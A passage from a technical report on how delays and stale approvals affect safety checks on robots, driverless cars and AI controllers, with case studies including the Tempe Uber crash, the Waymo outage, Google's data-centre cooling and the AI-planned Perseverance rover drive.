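| Last check | Commands carried out on a paused line | Commands carried out after a pause and resume |
|---|---|---|
| XAIR reads the copy | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Controller checks that the line is running | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Controller compares version numbers | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

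A controller that only checks the current state can't detect a pause that the operator has already lifted. Whether this matters depends on the task. If someone opened and closed a guard door while a command was waiting, a cautious designer might want the machine to plan again.

D'Agati and colleagues point out that the zeros follow from the design and that the 567 failures depend on when they injected the pauses. The length of the gap is more informative. With the components in separate containers on one server, the check on the copy missed at least half of the pauses made 6 to 16 ms after submission. The same was true at 20 to 40 ms on a local network, and from 160 ms up to the longest delay tested over a long-distance link. Recording the approval in the database in the same step as the check didn't help, and 569 of 1,100 commands still ran on a paused line.

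The full evaluation used six hardware setups, including a single server, the two networks, and small boards with ARM and RISC-V processors. The researchers also repeated the pause test on OpenPLC, an open-source industrial controller program. About one in six commands ran on a paused line when only XAIR checked them, but none of 180 did when the controller ran either check. All the controllers were software with no machinery attached, so the results show that the logic works but not how a real conveyor would respond.

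XAIR checked 148 to 168 commands a second on one core of a small board, taking about 6 ms for each. This delay is short enough for commands such as restarting a conveyor, but longer than the 5 ms between commands in Albus's servo layer.

### The cost of comparing versions

A version number can also make the system refuse a valid command. If the number goes up whenever anything in the database changes, a reading from an unrelated sensor can cause a refusal. The chance of a false refusal is roughly the number of updates per second multiplied by the time between XAIR's first check and its recheck. On the container testbed, a single version number for the whole database blocked 12 per cent of valid commands at 20 updates a second and 64 per cent at 100. Both figures imply about 6 ms between the checks.

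Version numbers that covered only the values a command relied on blocked no valid commands in that test, but they still blocked valid commands when a value changed constantly. In a replayed recording from a hydraulic test rig, 37 per cent of valid commands failed because the pressure had changed, although it never crossed its limit. A version number that goes up only when a condition switches between true and false prevented all of these failures, but it takes more work to maintain. With 1,000 conditions to track, the database in its original layout could process only 53 of the 100 updates arriving each second.

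Refusing a command when in doubt is sensible for a restart but dangerous for a stop, so XAIR releases stop commands without checking their conditions. Emergency stops bypass it entirely. A stop also cancels earlier commands to the same machine that XAIR hasn't yet released. XAIR released 238 of 330 restart commands after a stop without this rule, and none with it.

The controller can make sure an approval still holds when the action starts only for state that it keeps itself. If a command also depends on a recipe held in the factory's planning system, the controller has only a copy, which may be out of date. No controller keeps the position of a pedestrian, so the example robot can only measure it again.

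How often such changes matter depends on how long a command waits. D'Agati and colleagues analysed a production log from a workshop. When a decision was made at a random time while a machine was idle, the machine's state changed within a minute in less than 1 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent when the decision was made at the moment the machine became idle. Within an hour, the state changed in between 5 and 43 per cent of cases, depending on when the decision was made. A late check is therefore most useful for commands that wait for a person's approval.

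### Choosing a safeguard

A fixed age limit is the simplest safeguard, and aviation uses one. Airways New Zealand's *Latency Monitor Implementation in NZZO FIR* (2022) describes how aircraft in the country's oceanic airspace handle instructions more than 300 s old. Boeing-type systems show them to the crew with a warning, while Airbus-type systems reject them and notify the controller. Airbus aircraft rejected about two messages a month, out of about 35,000 received in a year.

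According to Airways New Zealand's *FANS1/A CPDLC Latency Timer Value* (2021), a safety standard pointed to a message age limit of 210 s, but planners in the North Atlantic chose 300 s because a shorter limit could have rejected messages that the ground system was still resending. Age limits also depend on accurate clocks. A software fault made Airbus aircraft reject two messages that were only 14 and 16 s old. D'Agati and colleagues allow for clock error by subtracting the largest expected difference between the clocks from the age limit.

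Rechecking just before the action starts responds to actual changes instead of elapsed time. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) tested this with an AI agent that operates a web browser. A monitor watches the page while the agent plans and blocks the action if anything relevant has changed. This added less than 0.05 s per action and shortened the unprotected time from about 10 s to 0.13 s. The monitor caught the harmful changes in all 14 test cases, but a new advertisement on the page can also trigger it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) combined the check and the action into one operation, which cut the average gap between them from 1.70 s to 0.07 s.

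A robot needs to recheck only what may have changed. The example robot could keep the language model's verdict on the load and repeat its 45 ms check of physical limits with a new distance reading. This would add at least 45 ms to the chain, but the distance reading would be about 145 ms old when the action took effect, instead of 662 ms. The robot would drive 0.29 m between the reading and the action, instead of 1.32 m.

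| Safeguard | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expire by age | Accurate clocks, and refusal of old approvals that are still correct | Any change within the age limit |
| Expire by margin | One measured quantity and a little arithmetic | Sudden changes, and hazards that the quantity doesn't reflect |
| Recheck before release | A new observation and another check for each action | Changes after the recheck, and changes made and undone before it unless it keeps a history |
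| Let the controller refuse | Changes to the controller's program, and version numbers limited to what each command relies on | Changes to anything the controller doesn't keep itself, such as a person's position |

These safeguards work well together. The example robot could reject any approval older than 750 ms, remeasure the distance ahead before releasing a movement, and have its motor controller refuse any command approved before the latest pause. Expiry by margin would add little, because people can start walking without warning. It works better for quantities that drift gradually, such as motor temperature.

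## Deciding what the machine does when a check is late

However well a designer times and arranges the checks, one will sometimes miss its limit. A moving robot can't simply do nothing while it waits, because without a new command it goes on moving. The designer has to choose its response in advance, and each choice is safe only under certain conditions:

| Choice | When it is safe | Where it fails |
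|---|---|---|
| Carry on | An earlier approval still covers the motion ahead, including a stop at the end | The approved stretch runs out |
| Hold the last command | The right command hardly changes during the delay | A robot coming out of a bend |
| Slow down | The machine stays controllable and nothing follows close behind | An aircraft near its stalling speed |
| Stop | The machine can stand safely wherever it comes to rest | An aircraft in flight, or a car on a junction |
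| Switch to a backup controller | The backup can still keep the machine safe from its present state | The switch comes too late |
| Ask a person | The machine can wait safely and someone is free to answer | Many machines ask at once |

Holding the last command when a check is late isn't inherently safe. Suppose a robot is turning at 30° a second and the command to straighten its wheels arrives half a second late. The robot is then 15° off course, and at 2 m/s it drifts sideways by about half a metre every second until it corrects its heading. Sending a command of zero won't necessarily stop the machine, either. Zero steering makes a car go straight, and zero torque can let a raised robot arm fall.

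Stopping suits a warehouse robot, which can stand still in an aisle until the check finishes, but stopping on a road can create a new hazard. When a power cut switched off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of junctions, and Fortune (2025) reported that other cars had to swerve around them.

The same power cut showed that asking a person can cause delays. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests came in a burst and created a backlog. Some replies arrived late, which added to the congestion. In response, Waymo gave its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross such junctions more decisively.

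A warehouse could have the same problem. Suppose a fleet has 100 robots and an operator needs 4.7 s per reply, as in Temel's test. If each robot asks for help every half hour, the replies take up about a quarter of one operator's time. If the lights fail and every robot asks once a minute, the warehouse needs at least eight operators. A designer who assumes that requests arrive independently will badly underestimate the wait when one event affects every robot.

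The operator may also be unreachable. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut disabled mobile networks as well as traffic lights. A request for help therefore needs its own time limit and a fallback that works without a person once that limit passes. According to AUTOCRYPT's summary, *The UN GTR for ADS*, new UN rules require an automated vehicle to bring itself to a safe, controlled state if the person it asks to take over doesn't respond.

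A fallback that is safe for one machine can also trap others. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law and policy, noted that some of the stopped taxis were blocking other driverless taxis, so clearing the streets could mean moving particular cars first. In a warehouse, the designer could keep robots from waiting in narrow aisles or in front of fire exits.

### Setting the time limit

A timeout helps only if the fallback still has time to work. The example robot must begin to brake within 750 ms of observing a stationary obstacle. If its brakes take 50 ms to respond, the timer must trigger them no later than 700 ms after the observation. The chain normally produces the check's result at about 612 ms, so the result can be about 88 ms late before the timer triggers the brakes.

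The timer should run on a component that keeps working if the check's computer freezes. When time runs out, the robot must treat the missing verdict as a refusal of the proposed action. It should discard a verdict that arrives late, because by then the robot is braking and is no longer where the check assumed. If timeouts keep happening, the robot should stay at a lower speed until several checks in a row have finished on time. Otherwise it may repeatedly stop and start.

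### One second in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car was designed to wait before braking in an emergency.

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for a deceleration that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When it detected one, it suppressed braking for one second while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. The human operator could also take over during that second, but the car didn't alert them when it began. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

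| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | 45 mph | The classification switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and the software predicted that she would stay out of the car's path |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | The software planned to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane |
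| 1.2 s | 43 mph | The software recognised an emergency and began to suppress braking |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | The suppression ended, an alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The operator turned the steering wheel |

The car covered about 19 m during the one-second wait, which left less than 4 m before impact. Even then it didn't brake hard, because Uber had designed it to use its strongest permitted braking only if that would prevent a collision, not to make one less severe.

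The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the wait's effect. The car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the wait began. If it had started braking at once within Uber's limits, it would have reached that point at about 30 mph instead of 39 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the speed would have been about 22 mph. The car wouldn't have stopped in time in either case, but a slower car would have given the pedestrian slightly longer to get clear.

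That extra time could have mattered. Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its automatic emergency braking would have responded. In the simulation, the brakes came on 1.4 s before impact, only 0.2 s before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. Uber had switched off Volvo's system during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

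The wait was only one of many causes. Uber's software had already lost more than four seconds by mispredicting the pedestrian's path. It discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification, and it wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB also cited Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency, as well as the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

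Uber later removed the wait and allowed hard braking even when it could only soften a collision, not prevent it. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, changed its software to account for people crossing anywhere, and put a second person in each car. In Uber's simulation of the same crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Most of that gain came from recognising the pedestrian sooner, since removing the wait could save only one second.

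### Letting the car brake before the check finishes

A command that makes a machine safer should not wait for checks meant for risky commands. Commands to speed up or enter an occupied aisle can wait for the whole chain of checks, but a command to brake needs only a quick test that it is well formed. If the example robot's brake command bypassed its four checks, the robot would begin to brake 0.92 m sooner.

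This rule has a limit, because needless emergency braking also causes harm. It can throw passengers forward, topple a load or cause a rear-end collision. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The count shows that such cars are exposed to rear-end collisions, but it doesn't separate sudden stops from ordinary ones, so we can't tell from it how many of the collisions were caused by false alarms.

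Even a rare error can cause frequent stops. If a detector examines ten images a second and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 images, the machine makes an emergency stop about every 2.8 hours. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the wait, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45 mph, so the result is weak evidence about faster driving.

A designer can compromise by braking gently while the system verifies the hazard. The table shows how far a car travelling at 43 mph, as in Tempe, would need to stop if it could apply its brakes instantly:

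| Response during the first second | Response afterwards | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| No braking | Brake at 7 m/s² | 46 m |
| Brake at 3 m/s² | Brake at 7 m/s² | 37 m |
| Brake at 7 m/s² | Brake at 7 m/s² | 27 m |

Gentle braking recovers almost half the distance lost by waiting. If the alarm proves false, the car has slowed by only about 7 mph, which is easier for a driver behind to handle than an emergency stop.

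The designer also has to choose carefully which commands count as safe. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi in San Francisco, and the taxi struck her. According to Cruise, which ran the taxi, its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her. Krisher (2023) reported that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed their software so that they would stay still in similar cases. Pulling over may be a sensible response to a minor collision, but it still moves the car, so the system needs to check what is around and under the car first. Only commands that reduce speed or force should bypass the chain, and even they need care where stopping is dangerous.

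### How many late commands a feedback loop can bear

A fast loop can often tolerate an occasional late command without using its fallback. In *Safety Analysis of Embedded Controllers under Implementation Platform Timing Uncertainties*, Hobbs, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) calculate how far a machine can stray from the path it would follow with every command on time, if at most $m$ commands in a row are late.

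They combine the machine's state $x$ and the command in force $u$ into one list of numbers, $z$. Multiplying $z$ by a matrix gives its value one control period later. The matrix depends on whether the next command is on time and on how the machine responds if it isn't:

$$M_{\text{on time}} = \begin{bmatrix} A & B \\ K_x & K_u \end{bmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{hold}} = \begin{bmatrix} A & B \\ 0 & I \end{bmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{zero}} = \begin{bmatrix} A & B \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

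The top row describes how the machine moves under the command in force, so it is the same in all three. The bottom row sets the next command. The controller calculates it from $x$ and $u$, repeats the old one or sends zero. A sequence of on-time and late commands then corresponds to multiplying by these matrices in order. The quantity of interest is the largest distance from the ideal path at any step up to a chosen limit $H$:

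$$d = \max_{\text{patterns}}\ \max_{t \le H}\ \lVert x_{\text{late}}[t] - x_{\text{ideal}}[t] \rVert$$

Over 100 steps, there are up to $2^{100}$ patterns of on-time and late commands, far too many to try. The researchers' most precise method works in short blocks:

1. Follow every permitted pattern for a few steps, such as 16.
2. Draw a box around all the states the machine could have reached. Keep a separate box for each number of late commands it has just had in a row, so that the next block doesn't exceed $m$.
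3. Repeat from those boxes until step $H$, and record the largest distance from the ideal path.

The boxes include some states that no pattern reaches, so the result is an upper bound on $d$.

The researchers applied this to a model of a small racing car that receives a steering command every 20 ms. The car starts 10 cm to one side of the line it should follow and must stay within 10 mm of its ideal path back to that line. If a command is late, the computer abandons the calculation and sends zero steering.

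| Late commands allowed in a row | Upper bound on deviation | Within the 10 mm limit | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7.0 mm | Yes | Yes |
| Two | 16.9 mm | Not shown | Yes |

The car is stable in both cases, so a test of stability alone would not have shown the difference. The car might still stay within the limit in the second case, because the true deviation may be smaller than the bound. The model is linear, so the bound is proportional to the starting error. If the car started 20 cm from the line, the bound for one late command would be 14 mm, which is also over the limit.

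The best response to a late command depends on the machine. Hobbs, Ghosh and colleagues compared the responses from 100 starting states for each of four systems, allowing at most two late commands in a row. For the car and a model of an aircraft's pitch, repeating the last command gave the smallest bound from every state. For an electric steering system, sending zero gave the smallest bound from every state, although repeating the last command tied with it from most.

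The designer also has to decide whether to abandon the late calculation or let it finish. Abandoning it frees the processor, but a check that always takes 45 ms would then never finish in a 20 ms loop. Letting it finish makes two commands late and delivers a result based on an old observation. In the comparison, letting the calculation finish did not give the smallest bound for any of the four systems.

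The analysis is useful only if something enforces the limit on late commands. For the racing car, a counter could allow one late command and switch to a backup controller if a second command is late.

A fixed limit can also be too pessimistic, because the worst pattern may never occur on the real computer. Yeolekar, Metta and colleagues model the computer's schedule together with the machine's motion in *Checking Scheduling-induced Violations of Control Safety Properties*. Their program uses a solver to search for patterns that break a safety limit, and rules out any that the schedule couldn't produce, until it finds a real violation or proves that none exists within the period studied. This method needs the shortest and longest running time of every task, so it suits simple checks better than language models.

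If a loop can safely miss some deadlines, the designer can use that time for other work. *REPOSE* (Banerjee and Hasan, 2026) uses it to clear the memory of a control program that may be under attack, or to restart the program. It reports an overhead of 0.06 per cent with the processor 80 per cent busy, compared with 29 per cent when the loop could miss no deadlines. If there is no room for this work, the system raises an alarm instead. A designer could fit an occasional extra safety check into a loop in the same way, but each miss used for a check leaves fewer for unexpected delays.

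### Testing with deliberate delays

A calculated time budget may leave out a delay or overestimate the machine's brakes. The designer can test the budget by delaying each verdict by a set time and increasing the delay until the machine breaks a safety limit. It is best to run this test in simulation first, then on the real machine with soft obstacles.

For the example robot, the limit is its 0.5 m clearance. Its normal delay is 662 ms and its budget is 750 ms, so at 2 m/s it should begin to fail when the added delay reaches about 88 ms. If it fails at 40 ms, either some stage takes 48 ms longer than the designer thought or the robot brakes at about 1.8 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². The designer can find out which from the robot's logs and a separate braking test. If the robot still passes at 200 ms, the designer should distrust the result, because the obstacle may be appearing at a favorable moment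 in the robot's cycle.

The designer should run this test once with the timeout off, to find the real budget, and again with it on. In the second test, the robot should brake when the timer expires and keep its clearance however long the check takes.

A few successful runs are not enough to show that the robot rarely fails. If it keeps its clearance in all 59 independent trials, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 5 per cent of such cases. Showing with the same confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 per cent takes 299 trials without a failure.

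The tests should also reproduce the conditions that make checks slow. The robot should run all its normal programs, plus others that compete for the processor, memory and network. The designer can then force timeouts in several ways:

- End the program that runs a check, and in another test freeze it. A frozen program is harder to detect because the computer may still list it as running.
- Cut the network connection to a remote model or operator.
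- Deliver verdicts just before and just after the time limit.
- Make every robot in the fleet ask for help at once.

The designer has to measure what the machine does as well as what it logs. For example, the Munich team's supervisor for driverless cars detected artificial gaps between trajectories but only recorded warnings.

Uber ran a related test in the opposite direction, shortening the one-second wait in steps and watching the effect before removing it completely. To choose the length of a deliberate wait, a designer needs to add delay to find when the machine becomes unsafe and shorten the wait to find when false alarms become a problem.

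Changing the model or a check can invalidate earlier timing results. A new language model may write longer answers, and a new check may slow the others by sharing their processor. The designer should repeat the timing tests after any change to the model, the checks, the prompt, the limit on answer length, the computer or the brakes.

### What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor needs enough detail to recalculate the budget and compare it with the tests:

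| Evidence | What it should contain | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Delay budget | The time allowed for each stage, and the speed, braking and sensor range assumed | One figure for every task |
| Timing logs | The time from observation to effect for each action, on the real machine under full load | Only averages, or times for separate components |
| Fallback plan | The trigger, the time needed and the safe state for each situation | "The machine stops" everywhere |
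| Delay tests | The added delay at which safety failed, compared with the budget | No failure point |
| Forced timeouts | The machine's measured movement after each fault | Only warnings in a log |
| Limit on late commands | The largest deviation, and the mechanism that enforces the limit | Only a proof of stability |
| Record of changes | The tests repeated after each change | Results from an earlier model |

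For a fleet, the assessor should also ask about events that affect every machine at once. After the San Francisco power cut, the autonomous-vehicle expert Philip Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that driverless taxis could handle an earthquake (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). Texas drew up stricter rules after driverless taxis blocked emergency crews, requiring licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026).

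Road vehicle assessors can now base such requests on the first global rules for driverless vehicles, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says the rules are built around a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. UN News (2026) adds that manufacturers must have audited safety management, use credible test environments and monitor how their vehicles perform on the road.

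That monitoring should count timeouts, late verdicts and needless stops per hour of operation. If an update doubles the number of timeouts, the fallback may still prevent harm, but the machine depends on it twice as often. The assessor should then ask for the timing tests to be repeated.

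## Deciding which tasks are slow enough for checks in sequence

A deliberative task is one whose next decision can wait for the whole chain of checks without raising the risk. For the example robot, choosing where to drive next is deliberative if it can stand at its charging point until the last check finishes, but correcting its steering at 2 m/s is not. Many tasks are harder to classify, and the time between decisions is not enough to classify them. Data-centre cooling systems and automated insulin pumps can both adjust their output every five minutes. An operator can reverse a bad cooling setting at the next step, but nobody can remove insulin from a patient, and it keeps lowering blood sugar for hours.

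### Four questions

A designer can ask the same four questions about any decision:

1. Does the slow tail of the whole chain fit the delay budget?
2. Will the facts behind the approval last that long?
3. Is there a safe state in which the machine can wait?
4. Can the machine undo the action?

Each row of this table describes a task that fails one question and passes the other three:

| Failed question | Task | Why it passes the others | Remedy |
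|---|---|---|---|
| Slow tail | The example robot drives towards a fixed rack at 2 m/s, and its chain sometimes takes 2 s | The rack won't move, and the robot can stop in the aisle or back away | Slow to 1 m/s before the check starts |
| Lasting facts | A parked robot requests entry to a single-lane aisle, and approval takes 30 s | Waiting costs only time, and the robot can back out again | Check that the aisle is still empty just before entering |
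| Safe waiting | A fixed-wing drone with ten minutes of fuel chooses between two landing fields, and its chain takes at most one minute | The fields won't change in a minute, and the drone can still switch to the other one | Approve a landing field before take-off, in case the chain refuses both |
| Undoing | A parked rover is about to cross soft sand | The rover can stay where it is, and the sand hardly moves | Add more checks, and use different sources of information |

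Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again.

Rare slow checks matter more when a machine makes decisions more often. Suppose one check in a thousand exceeds its time limit. A cooling system that decides every five minutes would have a late check about every three and a half days, while a motor drive that issues a command every 150 µs would have nearly seven a second. The motor drive therefore needs a true upper bound on checking time, but the cooling system can manage with a time limit that most checks meet and a fallback for those that don't.

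The budget also has to cover the time before the machine notices the hazard. *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* points out that an image-recognition model may not detect an obstacle with enough confidence until some frames after it comes into view, and that this delay varies with the model and the computer. If the example robot takes ten images a second and needs three extra images to recognise an obstacle, it loses 300 ms of the 550 ms it has for checks, leaving too little time for the 462 ms chain. A slower model could leave more time than a fast one if it recognises obstacles earlier.

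Irreversible actions have the most need for checks in sequence, and the designer can include many if the machine can wait safely and the facts will stay true until it acts. The task is difficult when the action is irreversible and either of those conditions fails. When a surgical robot cuts near a beating heart, for example, the tissue moves within a fraction of a second and the cut is permanent. A surgeon could approve a region for cutting in advance, and a fast filter could then keep the blade inside it.

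Many actions are reversible only up to a point. A laboratory robot that picks up the wrong bottle can put it back on the shelf until it pours. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robots that handle objects, that a mistake early in a task may cause no trouble until a much later step. They count an unrecoverable task state as a safety failure even if nothing has broken. The best time for a slow check is therefore just before the step that the robot can't reverse, when it can still wait and has the most recent information.

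### Tasks by decision time

4D/RCS, the hierarchy for driverless army vehicles that Albus described, was an earlier attempt to sort decisions by time. Slides from NIST, the US standards institute that helped to develop it, give nearly the same planning horizons as Albus, but with 50 s instead of a minute for the fourth layer. Across the four lowest layers, the horizon therefore grows tenfold from each layer to the next. NIST describes the lower layers, which pursue a goal, as reactive and the higher layers, which define one, as deliberative.

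The distinction is useful because a choice of goal can usually wait longer than a correction. But a layer may have much less time to wait than its planning horizon. The four checks and an average human reply take 5.2 s, about a tenth of the 50 s horizon but slightly longer than the 5 s Albus allows between plans at that layer. The hierarchy also sorts decisions only by time, so it doesn't separate those the vehicle can reverse from those it can't.

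The table below extends the scale to other machines. The two slowest examples come from *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) and *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (NASA JPL, 2026).

| Decision | Time between decisions | Decision intervals taken by the 462 ms chain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage for an electric motor | 0.15 ms | 3,080 | Wabersich and colleagues |
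| Balance of a humanoid robot | 1 ms | 462 | Figure |
| Steering of a small racing car | 20 ms | 23 | Hobbs, Ghosh and colleagues |
| Flight path of a drone | 100 ms | 4.6 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Path of a driverless vehicle around obstacles | 500 ms | 0.9 | Albus |
| Driverless vehicle's response to important objects | 5 s | 0.09 | Albus |
| Settings of a data centre's cooling system | 5 min | 0.0015 | Gamble and Gao |
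| Route for a Mars rover | 2 days | 0.000003 | NASA JPL |

In the first four rows, the chain is clearly too slow to approve each new command. In the fifth, it would leave only 38 ms of each interval for sensing and planning, unless the vehicle checked one plan while carrying out another. In the last three, the chain uses little of the interval, so the other three questions matter more.

The time between decisions only roughly indicates the delay budget. The rover could have stayed parked safely for a week. A cooling system that normally decides every five minutes may need to respond much sooner if a pump fails.

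### Data-centre cooling

In 2018, Google let an AI system control the cooling in several of its data centres directly. Gamble and Gao describe what happens every five minutes:

1. The system collects readings from thousands of sensors and sends them to neural networks in the cloud.
2. The networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use.
3. The system discards actions that it has low confidence in or that break safety limits set by the data centre's operators, and picks the most efficient of the rest.
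4. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen action against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.

The cloud and local checks therefore run in sequence. Gamble and Gao don't say how long the checks take, but five minutes is ample. Even the example robot's four checks and an average human reply would together take less than 2 per cent of that time.

The answers to the other questions are also favourable for cooling. Demand in a Google data centre is fairly stable, so a reading stays useful for a while. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also end AI control at any time, which returns the site to its conventional rules. The next decision can usually reverse a bad setting, which may otherwise persist.

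Operators would have time to approve every action, but doing so would take up too much of their attention. With a decision every five minutes, a site would need 288 approvals a day. The 2016 version of the system only made recommendations, which operators vetted and carried out themselves, and they told the developers that this took too much effort. The 2018 system instead lets operators set the limits and intervene when necessary.

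Google also gave up some energy savings by deliberately confining the AI to a narrow operating range. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency over the historical baseline rose from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent in nine months.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar method to a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Their system also decided every five minutes. It generated 100,000 possible actions that met fixed limits on the equipment, then predicted how each would affect the sensor readings. It kept an action only if

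$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction of several neural networks, $\sigma$ measures how far they disagree, $\alpha$ sets how cautious the check is and $u$ is the limit. Suppose the water must stay at or below 7.0°C. If the networks predict a maximum of 6.6°C with a standard deviation of 0.3°C, and $\alpha$ is 2, the result is 7.2°C and the system discards the action.

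This check is weaker than a fixed limit on a pump's speed because it depends on an accurate prediction. Luo and colleagues found it impossible to guarantee that future readings would stay within limits, although the sites could tolerate small violations. The information also goes out of date sooner than in a data centre, because cooling demand changes as people come and go.

The building's own control system made the last check, and it could change an action before passing it to the equipment. This protects the equipment, but if the action changes, the energy and temperature predictions are for an action the building never carried out. With five minutes available, a designer could have the system run the prediction check again on the changed action.

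The two sites used about 9 and 13 per cent less energy than under their conventional controllers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this evidence as two field experiments, not a lasting, widespread rollout. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from working sites has fallen behind new algorithms. One method it reviews corrects an AI controller's proposals before they take effect. This method led to far fewer temperature violations than building the limits into the reward the controller learned from, which supports keeping a separate check even when the controller has been trained to respect the limits.

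*LC-Opt* (2025), a simulation benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes introducing such a controller cautiously, in stages. Developers would test it in simulation, then with real control hardware, and then in "shadow mode", where it receives live data and logs its decisions without carrying them out. After that, it would control a small, non-critical part of the system under supervision. Shadow mode would also let a designer time the whole chain on live data, including slow cases, before anything depended on it.

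### Planning a drive on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover completed the first drives on another planet that an AI model had planned. It drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m two days later. Anthropic's model Claude studied images from orbit and data on the slope of the ground, then built a route from ten-metre segments and wrote the commands. The route went through several checks:

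- **The model's own review:** Claude looked for faults in its route and revised the waypoints, the fixed points at which the rover takes up new instructions.
- **Simulation:** Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, with more than 500,000 variables, to predict its positions and find hazards.
- **Human review:** The engineers made minor changes. Photographs from the ground, which Claude hadn't seen, gave a clearer view of sand ripples beside a narrow corridor, so the rover's drivers divided the route more finely there.

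Neither NASA JPL nor Anthropic says how long these checks took. Speed was not urgent, because the rover was parked and the rocks would not move. The orbital images were limited more by their viewpoint than by their age, so photographs from the ground gave the human reviewers information that a second look at the orbital images could not.

People could intervene freely before they sent the commands but had little chance to afterwards, because a signal took about 20 minutes each way. The rover averaged 1.6 m a minute during its two-and-a-half-hour drive on 10 December. If an engineer on Earth had spotted a hazard in a new image and immediately sent a command to stop, the rover would have driven about 65 m between taking the image and receiving the command.

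The rover therefore needs fast protection of its own. Its AutoNav system steers around obstacles between the waypoints, but it detects only what is visible from the rover's position and can't plan far ahead. The slower checks on Earth can find a large sand trap that AutoNav would detect too late, while AutoNav can avoid a rock too small to see from orbit.

Two successful drives are weak evidence of reliability, because a process that failed half the time would still complete two in a row one time in four. The drives also tested Claude together with the checks, including the engineers' corrections, so they don't show how Claude's original routes would have turned out.

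The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time they spend planning routes, which would make the checks a larger part of the job. If planning and checking each took two hours, halving the planning time would shorten the whole job by only a quarter. There would be some pressure to shorten the checks as well, but saving an hour would not justify a greater risk of stranding the rover.

### Dispatching power stations

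In power-grid dispatch, an operator sets how much electricity each power station should produce. On many grids, the operator repeats this every five minutes. Before accepting a set of outputs, software simulates the loss of each important line and generator to check that the rest of the grid could keep running. Staff in the control room can override the result.

Suppose an AI model proposed the outputs, and the software had to simulate 2,000 possible failures for each proposal, at 50 ms per simulation. Run one after another, the simulations would take 100 s. That fits into the five-minute interval, but if the software rejected the first two proposals, the third check would finish just as the interval ended, even if the model wrote its proposals instantly. The simulations are independent, so ten processors could reduce each check to 10 s.

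A power grid can tolerate a late dispatch for a limited time, because power stations can hold their last settings while a faster automatic controller corrects small imbalances every few seconds. This works only while the controller has spare generating capacity. If demand is rising quickly in the evening, a ten-minute delay could use up capacity that the grid needs in case a power station fails.

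Operators also schedule which power stations to start the next day. This task allows the most time for checks, possibly hours, but its inputs are less reliable because they include forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. A longer check can't correct errors in those forecasts. Parts of the schedule are also hard to undo, because a large steam-driven power station can take hours to start. Operators therefore keep reserves and rely heavily on correcting the schedule every five minutes with newer measurements.

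### What "in the loop" means

Researchers appear to disagree about how slow a check can be. Wu and colleagues say that VIRF, which takes 1 to 2 s to verify one step of a plan, is too slow for reactive tasks but suits checks before execution. Temel calls CT-SAFR's latency of under 500 ms suitable for real-time robotic control. Sinha and colleagues allowed a much longer delay in their AESOP system, which gave a language model 1.5 s to respond while a simulated drone flew at an average of about 2.5 m/s and replanned every 0.1 s.

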